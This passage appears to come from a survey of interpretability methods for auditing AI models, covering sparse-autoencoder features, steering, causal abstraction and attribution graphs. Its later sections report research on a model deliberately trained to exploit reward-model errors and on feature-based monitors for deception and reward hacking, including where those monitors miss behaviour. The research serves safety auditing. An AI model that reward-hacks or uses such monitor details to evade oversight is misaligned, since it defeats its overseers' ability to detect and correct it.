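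Instead of collecting the carriers, one can remove a direction from the activations altogether. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) argues for this after finding that removing a single unit that separated grammatical words from content words changed a model's predictions by a negligible amount. For a direction $\mathbf{w}$, the operation is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2}\,\mathbf{w}.$$

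This removes the concept wherever it lies along $\mathbf{w}$, whichever features put it there. It does not do the same as removing a group of narrow features. Take the earlier example of a probe for punctuation that has learned the sum of three separate directions, $\mathbf{d}_1$ for commas, $\mathbf{d}_2$ for full stops and $\mathbf{d}_3$ for question marks. On a comma, the activations contain $\mathbf{d}_1$, and removing the sum leaves

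$$\mathbf{d}_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}(\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2+\mathbf{d}_3) = \tfrac{2}{3}\mathbf{d}_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{d}_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{d}_3 .$$

Removing the sum of the three directions leaves two-thirds of the comma signal. A later layer that reads only commas may be barely affected, while one that reads punctuation in general now receives zero. Comparing this with removing all three directions can therefore help an auditor decide between "the model uses punctuation" and "the model uses three separate marks". If removing the sum is enough to abolish the behaviour, the broad claim gains support. If the behaviour disappears only when all three directions are removed, the narrow claims fit better.

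If removing a concept leaves the behaviour unchanged, the result is ambiguous, as it is with features. Barez and colleagues note that the behaviour can survive because the model also holds the information elsewhere, and that removal is often imperfect, leaving some of the concept behind or damaging other concepts.

### Proportionality and the pigeon

Even when removing a feature clearly changes the behaviour, the auditor has to decide how broadly to state the cause. Philosophers have discussed this problem using Stephen Yablo's (1992) example of a pigeon that is trained to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet chip. Both "because the chip is scarlet" and "because the chip is red" are true in some sense, but most people find the second a better explanation. The first wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson chip.

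| Stated cause | Would the pigeon peck at a crimson chip? | Would it peck at a blue chip? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is scarlet | Suggests no | Suggests no |
| The chip is red | Suggests yes | Suggests no |
| The chip is coloured | Suggests yes | Suggests yes |
| What the pigeon does | Yes | No |

The stated cause should be proportional to the effect, meaning just specific enough to bring it about. Some readers take Yablo's proportionality requirement as a claim about what causes are. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) follows the philosopher James Woodward in treating proportionality as a standard for good causal explanations, and an auditor needs only this more modest reading.

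To apply this in an audit, the auditor should vary the input around the reported concept, find where the behaviour starts and stops, and choose a description that covers the same cases. The model in the earlier example capitalises the next word after full stops and question marks but not after commas. "Full stop" is too narrow a cause and "punctuation" too broad, while "end of sentence" is about right. This is like checking a description's precision and recall, but against the behaviour instead of the feature's firings. The best description may not match any single feature. A small dictionary might contain only a "punctuation" feature, and a large one only a separate feature for each mark. The auditor would then have to report "end of sentence" as a group of two features from the large dictionary, one for full stops and one for question marks.

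Proportionality can favour a narrow word over a broad one. If the pigeon pecks only at scarlet, it still pecks at the scarlet chip, but "red" is now the wrong explanation. Only showing the pigeon other shades of red can reveal this, and an auditor who prefers short, readable headings is likely to skip that step. If a model writes insecure code only when the prompt mentions one particular year, a report that its code depends on "dates" would lead the developer to the wrong fix. A test on random dates would probably miss the problem, because few of them would fall in that year.

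Sometimes the pattern has no natural name. A pigeon might peck at scarlet and blue but no other colour, and the proportional explanation is "because it is scarlet or blue". *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* penalises longer phrases but also considers what the listener needs to decide. In its example, the listener wants to show off the pigeon's pecking and is choosing which targets to buy: scarlet only, scarlet and crimson, scarlet and blue, or any colour. For that purpose, the clumsy phrase is worth using despite its length. Features from SAEs with absorption need similar phrases, such as "words that begin with 'sta', except 'state'".

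Real behaviour also tends to vary by degree. If a pigeon pecks at 95% of scarlet chips, 60% of crimson ones and 5% of blue ones, no colour word marks the boundary, and an auditor would do better to report the three rates. One feature can also have several proportional descriptions, because it can affect several behaviours. A full-stop feature may lead the model to capitalise the next word, which question marks also do, and to insert a space, which commas also do. The appropriate breadth is "end of sentence" for capitals and "punctuation" for spaces. A report should therefore label the feature's effect on a named behaviour, not the feature alone.

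### Causal abstraction

Proportionality is a criterion for choosing among descriptions of one cause. An audit may also describe a computation with several steps, for instance "the model checks whether the sentence has ended, then decides whether to use a capital". Causal abstraction is a formal method for testing whether such a coarse description fits the network. The auditor writes the description as a small program whose variables each take definite values, then specifies an alignment between each variable and the part of the network's activations that should correspond to it.

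The test uses pairs of inputs, a base and a source. The auditor runs the network on the source and records the part of the activations aligned with a variable. The network then runs on the base, but with that part replaced by the recorded one. The program undergoes the same swap. If the description is right, both should give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls the share of agreements interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

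$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{Z\leftarrow s}(b) = P_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big].$$

$D$ is the set of pairs, $N_{Z\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ after the swap in part $Z$, and $P_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the program's output after the same swap in variable $V$. The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the program has one variable, "the sentence has ended", and the network uses a capital if either its full-stop feature or its question-mark feature is active. The table shows every swap between three sentences that differ only in their punctuation mark. The auditor first aligns the variable with the full-stop feature alone, then with both features.

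| Base | Source | Program predicts | Swapping the full-stop feature | Swapping both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Comma | No capital | No capital | No capital |
| Full stop | Question mark | Capital | No capital (wrong) | Capital |
| Question mark | Full stop | Capital | Capital | Capital |
| Question mark | Comma | No capital | Capital (wrong) | No capital |
| Comma | Full stop | Capital | Capital | Capital |
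| Comma | Question mark | Capital | No capital (wrong) | Capital |

Aligning the concept with the full-stop feature alone gives an IIA of 3/6, while aligning it with the group of two features gives 6/6. The description "the sentence has ended" was correct from the start, but the full-stop feature is too narrow to represent it, because all three errors involve a question mark.

An accuracy of 50% is low, because even a network that always produced a capital would agree with the program on four of the six swaps. The score also depends on which pairs are included. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so for such pairs IIA is just the program's ordinary accuracy. Adding the three identical pairs would raise the narrow alignment's score from 50% to 67%.

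High accuracy also doesn't show that the description's level of detail is the only correct one. The network above distinguishes full stops from question marks, yet the program that merges them passes every test, because capitalisation depends only on whether the sentence has ended. If the auditor also recorded whether the next sentence reads like an answer, swapping a full stop for a question mark might reveal the difference. Causal scrubbing, a related method that Barez and colleagues describe, deliberately swaps in activations from inputs that the description treats as equivalent and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. If the behaviour changes, the description is too coarse for it.

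A more serious problem is that researchers are free to choose the alignment. A concept need not lie in one feature or along one direction, so they often train a function that transforms the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates and transform back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that more complex functions achieve higher IIA. Accuracy exceeded 80% with non-linear functions, even on networks whose weights were still random. Such a network has learned nothing, so the match must come from the function. The paper concludes that causal abstraction is vacuous unless one restricts the alignment in advance. But restricting it to linear functions, as researchers usually do, could miss information that a network stores non-linearly.

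An SAE offers auditors one workable restriction, because training fixes its features before the auditor chooses the program to test. The restriction weakens if the auditor then searches thousands of features for the combination with the highest IIA. It would help to choose the combination on one set of pairs, report its accuracy on another, and run the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If the copy scores nearly as well, the result gives little information about the model.

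### The coffee feature that fires on coffins

Templeton and colleagues presented steering as evidence that their feature descriptions are accurate. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the steering results with Llama 3.1 8B and published SAEs that have about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

The basic results held up. A layer 18 feature described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they suppressed it, the model no longer named coffee as the Brazilian crop that is part of a Swedish breakfast.

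A feature in layer 29 had an equally plausible description, "references to coffee", but it fired on the token "coff" in general, including at the start of "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The ordinary model wrote about a "coffin", but when the feature was strongly suppressed, it used "casket" instead.

This experiment is a good test of specificity because "coffee" and "the token 'coff'" predict the same firings and much the same effects in texts about drinks, and only a case like the coffin separates them. The model could still refer to the coffin but no longer used the word "coffin", so the feature apparently controls a piece of spelling. Similarly, a feature described as "Morocco" also fired on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". Another feature, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences,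 also fired on exposure in photography, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a text about camera settings.

Accurate names would not always have told the features apart. Layer 18 alone has five features whose descriptions mention coffee, such as "coffee and coffee-related experiences" and "cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to match each description and measured which feature responded most. The matching feature responded most for only two of the five sets. The feature described as "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on the word "coffee" by itself but did fire on "cup of poison". Across all layers, three features had the same description, "references to coffee", but different effects on the output.

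Whether a feature appears sufficient also depends on how much the auditor strengthens it. A small increase in a tennis feature's strength changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase produced tennis. An auditor who tried only the small increase would have rejected an accurate label.

Ronge and colleagues say they hand-picked these examples, and they do not estimate how common such failures are. They argue that easily found failures are already a concern where safety depends on the method. The layer may explain part of the difference between the two coffee features. The researchers found that steering worked best in the middle of the network, and features close to the output may more often relate to the next piece of text than to the text's topic.

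### AxBench and the replies to it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison. They took 500 descriptions of SAE features for each of two layers in two Gemma models and tested how well various methods could detect each described concept in text and steer the model to write about it. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

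| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model, or prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, trained on both tasks together | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature with the given description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
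| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The SAE features did worse than far simpler methods, including the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. For auditors, the contrast between the detection and steering columns matters more than the ranking. The probe was among the best methods for detection but nearly the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature raised detection from 0.70 to 0.92 but made steering slightly worse. A direction that closely tracks a concept may therefore give little control over whether the model writes about it.

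The features may affect the model's behaviour despite their low steering scores. Strong steering makes a model less fluent and worse at following instructions, and both lower the score. Wu and colleagues also attribute the low scores partly to the automatic descriptions they used, which tend to name individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A feature with a wrong description will fail the steering test even when its effect is strong and consistent.

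*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates features by their role, using an input score and an output score. Each feature's direction makes certain output tokens more likely. The input score is high when these tokens match the text on which the feature fires, and the output score is high when they match what the model writes when the feature is strengthened. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores steered poorly even when they looked relevant to the concept. Descriptions based on the text that makes features fire would therefore tend to favour features that steer poorly.

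In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed how features get their labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and treated the users' tags, such as "baseball", as concepts. For each feature and tag, they computed a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They dropped rare tags, as well as features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches in each case. For several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features came close to AxBench's result for LoRA but remained below prompting.

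This is encouraging for the label-matching methods described earlier, but the comparison is uneven because tags are simpler than most automatic descriptions, and prompting also scored higher with them. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that the gap between SAE steering and prompting nearly closed on the score for including the concept, which easier labels alone would not explain. Still, part of the improvement came from the choice of features, because the selected ones steered better than random ones even with their old descriptions. The result therefore shows that some features have the effects a well-matched label suggests, but not that a typical feature does.

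The two replies also differ on what makes a good selection. Steering became only modestly worse when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score. For their features, matching a label's breadth to the text was already a fair guide to the effect. An auditor can't yet assume this is true of other features and would have to run the intervention.

Even successful steering can seem to support a label that is too broad. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) strengthened three features that ranked highest for reasoning in a Gemma 3 model. On difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, and on competition mathematics it fell or stayed the same. Higher accuracy would not have shown that these were reasoning features either, because simple changes of wording can raise scores on such tests without engaging any reasoning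 mechanism. To defend "reasoning" against a narrower label such as "words that often introduce a reasoning step", an auditor would need a case where the two labels predict different behaviour, like the coffin case for coffee.

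## How much detail can readers use, and what does grouping hide?

A label can describe a feature's effect correctly and still be of little use to the person judging the model. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well ordinary people understand the features of six vision models. Two were supervised, meaning they were trained on images labelled with categories. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on unlabelled or captioned images.

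The researchers trained an SAE on each model and picked the features that mattered most for classifying 559 images. Participants saw nine images on which a feature fired strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some participants then clicked on a new image where they expected the feature to fire, and others described the feature in words. About 440 people took part, and the researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

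Earlier studies instead showed people images with high and low activation, then asked which of two new images activated the feature. Colin and colleagues repeated this test but replaced the high-activation images with uninformative ones. People should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60% for one model and 54% for another, probably because the low-activation images showed them what the feature does not respond to. This kind of elimination helps less when people have to click on a region.

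A click on a spot with average activation scored 50 out of 100. The larger supervised model had a median score of 86, while the four foundation models, which are about the same size, scored between 71 and 80. The larger supervised model also scored higher than all four on how well each written description matched the images (plausibility) and how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were (agreement).

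Models tended to score higher the more their features fired on small regions of an image (locality) and the more they agreed with human judgments of coarse similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Agreement on fine similarity, for instance about two species of butterfly, was not associated with higher scores. The table shows the correlations across the six models.

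| Property of the model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity, first dataset | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity, second dataset | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarity, first dataset | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Fine similarity, second dataset | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Accuracy at classifying images | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
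| Accuracy at outlining objects | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |

With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The correlation with coarse similarity exceeds that threshold on one dataset but not the other. The small sample also makes it hard to show that two things are unrelated, so the −0.77 in the last row is weak support for the claim that a model's abilities are unrelated to how readable its features are. Colin and colleagues acknowledge the low statistical power and note that locality and coarse agreement may go together, in which case six models are too few to separate them.

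The study doesn't test whether audits should report in broad categories. Coarse agreement is a property of a whole model, and a model could have it even if all its features were narrow. For each model, participants saw features from only one SAE and described them in their own words, so the researchers never compared a broad report with a detailed one. Locality may even favour detail, since a feature for an eye covers less of an image than a feature for a whole animal.

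The scoring can also miss differences in how broad the descriptions are. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 for plausibility when the researchers compared them with whole images. The narrower description scored higher (0.29 against 0.26) only when they cropped the images to the region where the feature fired.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2's features (3.68 out of 5), but they were worst at predicting where those features fire and agreed least about what they mean. A board member who finds an audit report clear may therefore still have misread it. Readable features were not especially stable either. When Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each model with a different random seed, 50% to 84% of the features in the first SAE had a match in the second, and leaving out the unmatched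 ones changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points.

Some features are hard to understand whether a report describes them narrowly or broadly. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), asked 16 non-experts to rate SAE features and neurons from every layer of vision models. They found the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer, but the middle layers were harder than the early and late ones. Middle-layer features included the narrow space between two objects and the vanishing point of a picture. A broader label such as "geometry" would be easier to understand, but readers would learn almost nothing about these features from it.

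### From separate features to supernodes

An audit may also have to explain how features work together to produce an answer, which takes far more detail than a list of features. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers on attribution graphs, which use arrows to show how features influence one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic has since used such graphs in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

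The method replaces the SAE with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, the transcoder has a large dictionary of features, only a few of which fire at a time, but it learns to reproduce the outputs of the network's MLP layers, which process each token separately. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

An attribution graph describes how the model responds to one particular prompt. It has a node for each active feature, each token in the prompt and each likely output, as well as error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The arrow from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

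$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much each unit of that strength adds to the input of $t$. The total input to $t$ is the sum of the arrows pointing to it, so one can read off how much each earlier feature contributed.

The weights add up neatly because the researchers hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from. The graph can therefore show which information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it.

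About a hundred features are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by removing nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers merge related features by hand into "supernodes".

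Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They went from separate features to a readable diagram as follows:

1. They computed the graph for this prompt and pruned it.
2. They read passages on which the remaining features fire and gave the features rough labels.
3. They merged features that had related meanings and played a similar part in the graph. The resulting supernodes included "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".
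4. They drew arrows between supernodes to summarise the influence of one group on another.

In the finished diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas" and "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both paths end at "say Austin". The model seems to work out the state before naming its capital, although the researchers also found a shortcut that works alongside these two steps.

They then tested the diagram on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model answered with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the "Texas" group and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

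These tests are good evidence for an intermediate step that involves Texas. Lindsey and colleagues call the diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

### What a supernode can hide

A supernode can hide that its features have opposing effects. Suppose a "Texas" group has three features, whose arrows to "say Austin" have weights of +6, +1 and −4. If the diagram adds them up, the reader sees a single arrow of +3. Suppressing the whole group makes "Austin" less likely, as the +3 arrow implies, but suppressing only the third feature makes it more likely. If the group instead had two features, with weights of +4 and −4, the arrow would disappear and the group would seem to have no influence.

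In a safety audit, a group labelled "dangerous request" might contain one feature that promotes a refusal and another that promotes a detailed answer. Suppressing the group would show only the net effect, so an auditor would also have to suppress each feature separately. Even that can miss a feature's role if other features can take over when it is suppressed, as with the redundant features discussed earlier.

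Members of a group may also fire in different contexts. An attribution graph can't show this, because it covers a single prompt and every feature in it is active on that prompt. One member of the "Texas" group might fire on any mention of the state and another only in questions about geography. The group would still be a fair summary of the Dallas prompt, but an auditor who used it to monitor the model on other prompts would find that its members don't always fire together.

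*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) deals with this by testing features on several related prompts and grouping them by how they respond, for instance when Oakland replaces Dallas. After such a swap, 64% of features in early layers kept their role, while features that promote a particular answer were specific to the prompt and sat in later layers. An auditor could report the first kind as part of a general mechanism and restrict claims about the second to the prompts tested.

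The method also gives an idea of how much is lost by making the graphs easier to read. The grouped graphs kept 83% of the original explanation by one measure, completeness. By a stricter measure, replacement, only 54% of the influence ran all the way from the prompt to the answer through the features. The developers accepted this loss deliberately. Their post of the same name, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, adds that they had used only short factual prompts on a small model, Gemma-2-2B, and had not yet run interventions.

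Another problem is that analysts can choose what belongs in a group. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before running the interventions, so they could not adjust a group until it passed. However, other groupings might also have passed. If someone had divided the "Texas" features into "Texas cities" and "Texas as a state", suppressing both groups together would have produced the same result. A successful test of the whole group therefore doesn't show that its boundary is in the right place.

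Even a consistent rule for drawing boundaries depends on what the analyst wants to compare. For example, the features for definite articles and possessives described earlier have almost the same effect but rarely fire together. An analyst would merge them when grouping by effect, but not when grouping by the text that activates them.

Automating the grouping makes it faster and easier to repeat. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model reads descriptions of the features and sorts them into supernodes. These groups scored as well as human-made ones on automated measures of interpretability. On capital-city questions like the Dallas example, the method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts.

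This is an easy case, though, because everyone knows in advance that the intermediate step should be a state. A language model given only descriptions also can't detect whether two features have opposite effects, and it will repeat any errors in the descriptions. Agreement between an automatic grouping based on descriptions and one based on behaviour would be stronger evidence for a boundary than either grouping alone.

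Audits of vision models can also group each feature's activations across the hundreds of patches in an image. Kim, Kim and colleagues average each feature's activation over all patches before tracing its influence, arguing that many patches carry similar features. Their circuits accounted for 94% of the supervised model's behaviour, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so the simplification loses little by that measure. But such a circuit doesn't show which part of the image mattered. If a feature for metal is important, the metal could be on the object or in the background, and only the first would be a good reason for the model's answer.

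A reader who doubts a grouping needs to see the separate features behind it. Lindsey and colleagues publish interactive versions of their graphs for this purpose, although nobody outside Anthropic can run new interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can check open models more easily. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have worked together to replicate and extend attribution graph research.

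### Concepts that nobody was looking for

Sorting features into a prepared list of categories can also hide unexpected findings. An auditor who sorts every feature this way will either force an unexpected one into an existing category or leave it under "other". For example, if the base64 feature for hidden text had been reported under the heading "base64", readers would not have learned that the model distinguishes encoded text from other encoded data.

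In June 2025, Peng, Kleinberg, Garg and two colleagues argued that finding such unknown concepts is what SAEs are good for. They were responding to disappointing results like those described earlier, where probes were better than SAEs at detection and prompting was better at steering. In those tests, the researchers already knew the concept, so they could write instructions or label examples for it. A method that uses this knowledge directly has an advantage over an SAE, which learns its features without it.

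When nobody knows what to look for, there are no labels to train a probe on. An SAE can still list candidate features, and people can decide which ones deserve attention. In an audit, this favours SAEs for the open question of what the model represents, and probes for checking a specific claim, such as that the model has no representation of a hazardous topic.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts is useful, but an unknown concept becomes known once an auditor has recognised and described it. Someone can then label examples and train a probe, which may well detect the concept better than the original feature. The SAE's advantage is therefore in finding the concept, and it helps only if the auditor can work out what the feature means. This is also a reason to start an open-ended audit with narrow features and group them later, because an auditor can't recover a distinction that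 the first summary left out.

Sometimes no existing word fits a feature. In a 2025 position paper, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so people will need new words for machines' concepts. They argued that a good new word is general enough to reuse often but detailed enough to be informative. An auditor choosing between "comma" and "punctuation" faces the same tradeoff, but could also invent a word for a category in between.

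Researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for these words. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. This shows that a model can learn to respond to an invented word. An audit needs people to learn a word for something in the model and apply it correctly, and the two demonstrations do not show that people can do this.

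### Features without a name

A medical study shows how useful features can be without names. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for new signs of disease rather than judging a model, but they faced the same problem of interpreting features. They trained one SAE on embeddings from Merlin, a vision model for abdominal CT scans, and others on embeddings of radiology reports and laboratory results. Of 4,285 features, they kept the 397 that predicted at least one of 141 diagnoses one to four years later.

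A language model then wrote a one-sentence summary of each of these features after comparing data from 20 patients who strongly activated the feature with data from 20 who did not. For features of the scans, it read the radiologists' reports instead of the images. To test each summary, the researchers gave a language model 40 new cases, told it that half activated the feature, and asked it to sort them. A feature counted as interpretable if at least 75% of the answers were correct, a score that guessing would reach about once in 500 attempts.

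By this standard, 88.6% of the features from radiology reports were interpretable, but only 52.5% of those from scans. Holland and colleagues take this to mean that radiologists don't consistently record nearly half of the image concepts that predict disease. A feature could also fail the test because it responds to a mixture of unrelated things, or because the language model overlooked a pattern that the reports do contain.

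Missing documentation explains why at least one feature went undescribed. The language model could not describe feature I76, which predicted later sepsis and bacterial pneumonia. Radiologists who looked at the scans saw severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel. Existing terms were enough to describe the feature, but recognizing it required the right training and access to the images. An auditor should therefore not call a feature uninterpretable just because an automatic description has failed.

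The 52.5% that passed may not have descriptions of the right breadth either. The test contrasts strong activation with little or none, so a description that is somewhat too broad or too narrow could still pass, as in the earlier example with commas. Holland and colleagues suggest also comparing each feature with neighbouring features and with clinically similar patients who don't activate it.

Feature I87 is a harder case, because even the radiologists could not fully characterise it. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other feature. Of these associations, 93 held up at a second hospital and 73 at a group of hospitals in another part of the United States. After the researchers adjusted for factors including age, smoking and other features, 52 of the 96 remained. They traced the feature to the area around the liver, spleen, nearby veins and duodenum by masking parts of 15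 scans. It often occurs in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but the removal didn't explain its link with later disease.

The usual objection to reporting such a feature, that outsiders can hardly check it, is only partly true of I87. Holland and colleagues have released the trained SAE, and the name "I87" is enough to identify the feature in it. Another hospital can therefore run Merlin on its own scans, measure I87 and see whether it predicts the same diagnoses.

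An outsider can't, however, dispute what I87 means. Someone who doubts the label "coffee" can check whether the feature activates on a sentence about a coffin, but nobody can write such a near miss for I87, because nobody knows what would count as one. Its meaning is also tied to one particular SAE. If a second SAE trained with a different seed had no matching feature, researchers would have no description to help them decide whether some other feature captured the same thing.

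An unnamed feature is even harder to compare with a rule. If a regulation prohibits decisions based on a patient's ethnicity, a regulator who learns that a model relies on feature I87 can't tell whether the model complies. The auditor can at least compare the feature with labelled data on ethnicity, sex or the type of scanner and report how closely they match. This can rule out particular interpretations, but only those for which someone has thought to label data.

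## What level of detail have published audits reported?

Most features in audits of language models have names, such as "strategic manipulation", unlike feature I87. Outsiders often cannot inspect the models' internals to check these features, so readers depend on what the auditors disclose about which units they examined, how they selected, named and grouped them, and what they checked.

### A hidden objective with a known answer

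In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a flaw in a language model and tested auditors on it. They taught the model about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. For instance, the model learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and it added chocolate to dishes that don't call for it.

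Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the model. Three of them had access to its internals and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find it. The extra access clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much SAEs contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data.

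An auditor could describe this model narrowly ("it adds chocolate to recipes") or broadly ("it does whatever it believes reward models prefer"). Marks and colleagues could show that the broad description was right, because the model also exploited supposed reward-model errors that training had never rewarded it for exploiting. Even a complete list of the rewarded behaviours would not have predicted this. Auditors of an ordinary model have no such record of what training rewarded, so they have to work out for themselves how far a behaviour extends.

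### How Anthropic picks features to monitor

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers used the SAE to read individual transcripts and to monitor part of the training for concepts such as deception and distress.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a larger version of this monitoring. It works as follows:

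1. The researchers list concepts in advance, including reward hacking (earning a high score by unintended means), unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress.
2. An automated pipeline writes contrasting pairs of texts for these concepts, and the researchers use them to find the matching SAE features. They add other features that they noticed while reading single transcripts.
3. They sample transcripts from training and record each feature's highest activation in each transcript. They flag a transcript if this value is in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
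4. A pipeline based on Claude sorts the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers remove clusters where the feature fired for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction.
5. They filter the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour and read the most concerning ones themselves.

The list of concepts largely sets the level of detail here, before anyone looks at a transcript. This suits a company that wants to know whether deception occurred, but the monitoring can miss kinds of behaviour that aren't on the list. Adding features from individual transcripts helps only with behaviour that somebody has already noticed.

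Sorting the flagged transcripts also shows that the features are broader than the findings. A feature that fires both when the model deceives someone and when it reads a novel about deception responds to the topic of deception. The finding that the model behaved deceptively is narrower, and it depends on the sorting as much as on the feature. Anthropic doesn't report how often the sorting is wrong.

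The pipeline groups transcripts, not features, so it avoids one problem with the supernodes described earlier, where features with opposite effects can cancel out. But the share of flagged transcripts means little by itself. On transcripts like those in the calibration set, each feature flags about 1%, however rare the behaviour is. With $n$ features that peak independently of one another, the share of transcripts with at least one flag is

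$$1 - 0.99^{n},$$

which is about 10% for ten features and 39% for fifty. The card gives no number of features. Long transcripts also have more tokens on which a feature can peak, so they are more likely to exceed the threshold unless the calibration corrects for length. The flags are useful for deciding what to read, and Anthropic uses them that way.

The card illustrates features with passages on which they fire strongly and with the output tokens they promote, which gives readers some basis for judging the names. However, it reports no near misses and no test of how well the names predict weaker firings. It also doesn't state who or what wrote the names.

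### Selecting features by how much they change

An auditor can also select features without a list of concepts, by looking for those that training changes most. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6, inspecting by hand the features whose activations changed most between checkpoints. Features for AIs in science fiction became less active on tests of whether the model would misbehave as an agent. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became significantly more active across a broad range of evaluations.

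The main advantage of this method is that it found spirituality without anyone having to list it in advance. But the researchers chose which of the changed features to show, describing them as the more notable and interpretable ones. A change that no feature expresses clearly would probably not appear in the card. The names are also quite broad. "AI-related concepts" could include anything from a robot in a film to a language model explaining what it is.

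Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a similar comparison in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad answers in one narrow area, and it then behaved badly in unrelated areas too. They looked for SAE features that had become more active and tested them by steering. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it improved the fine-tuned model's behavior.

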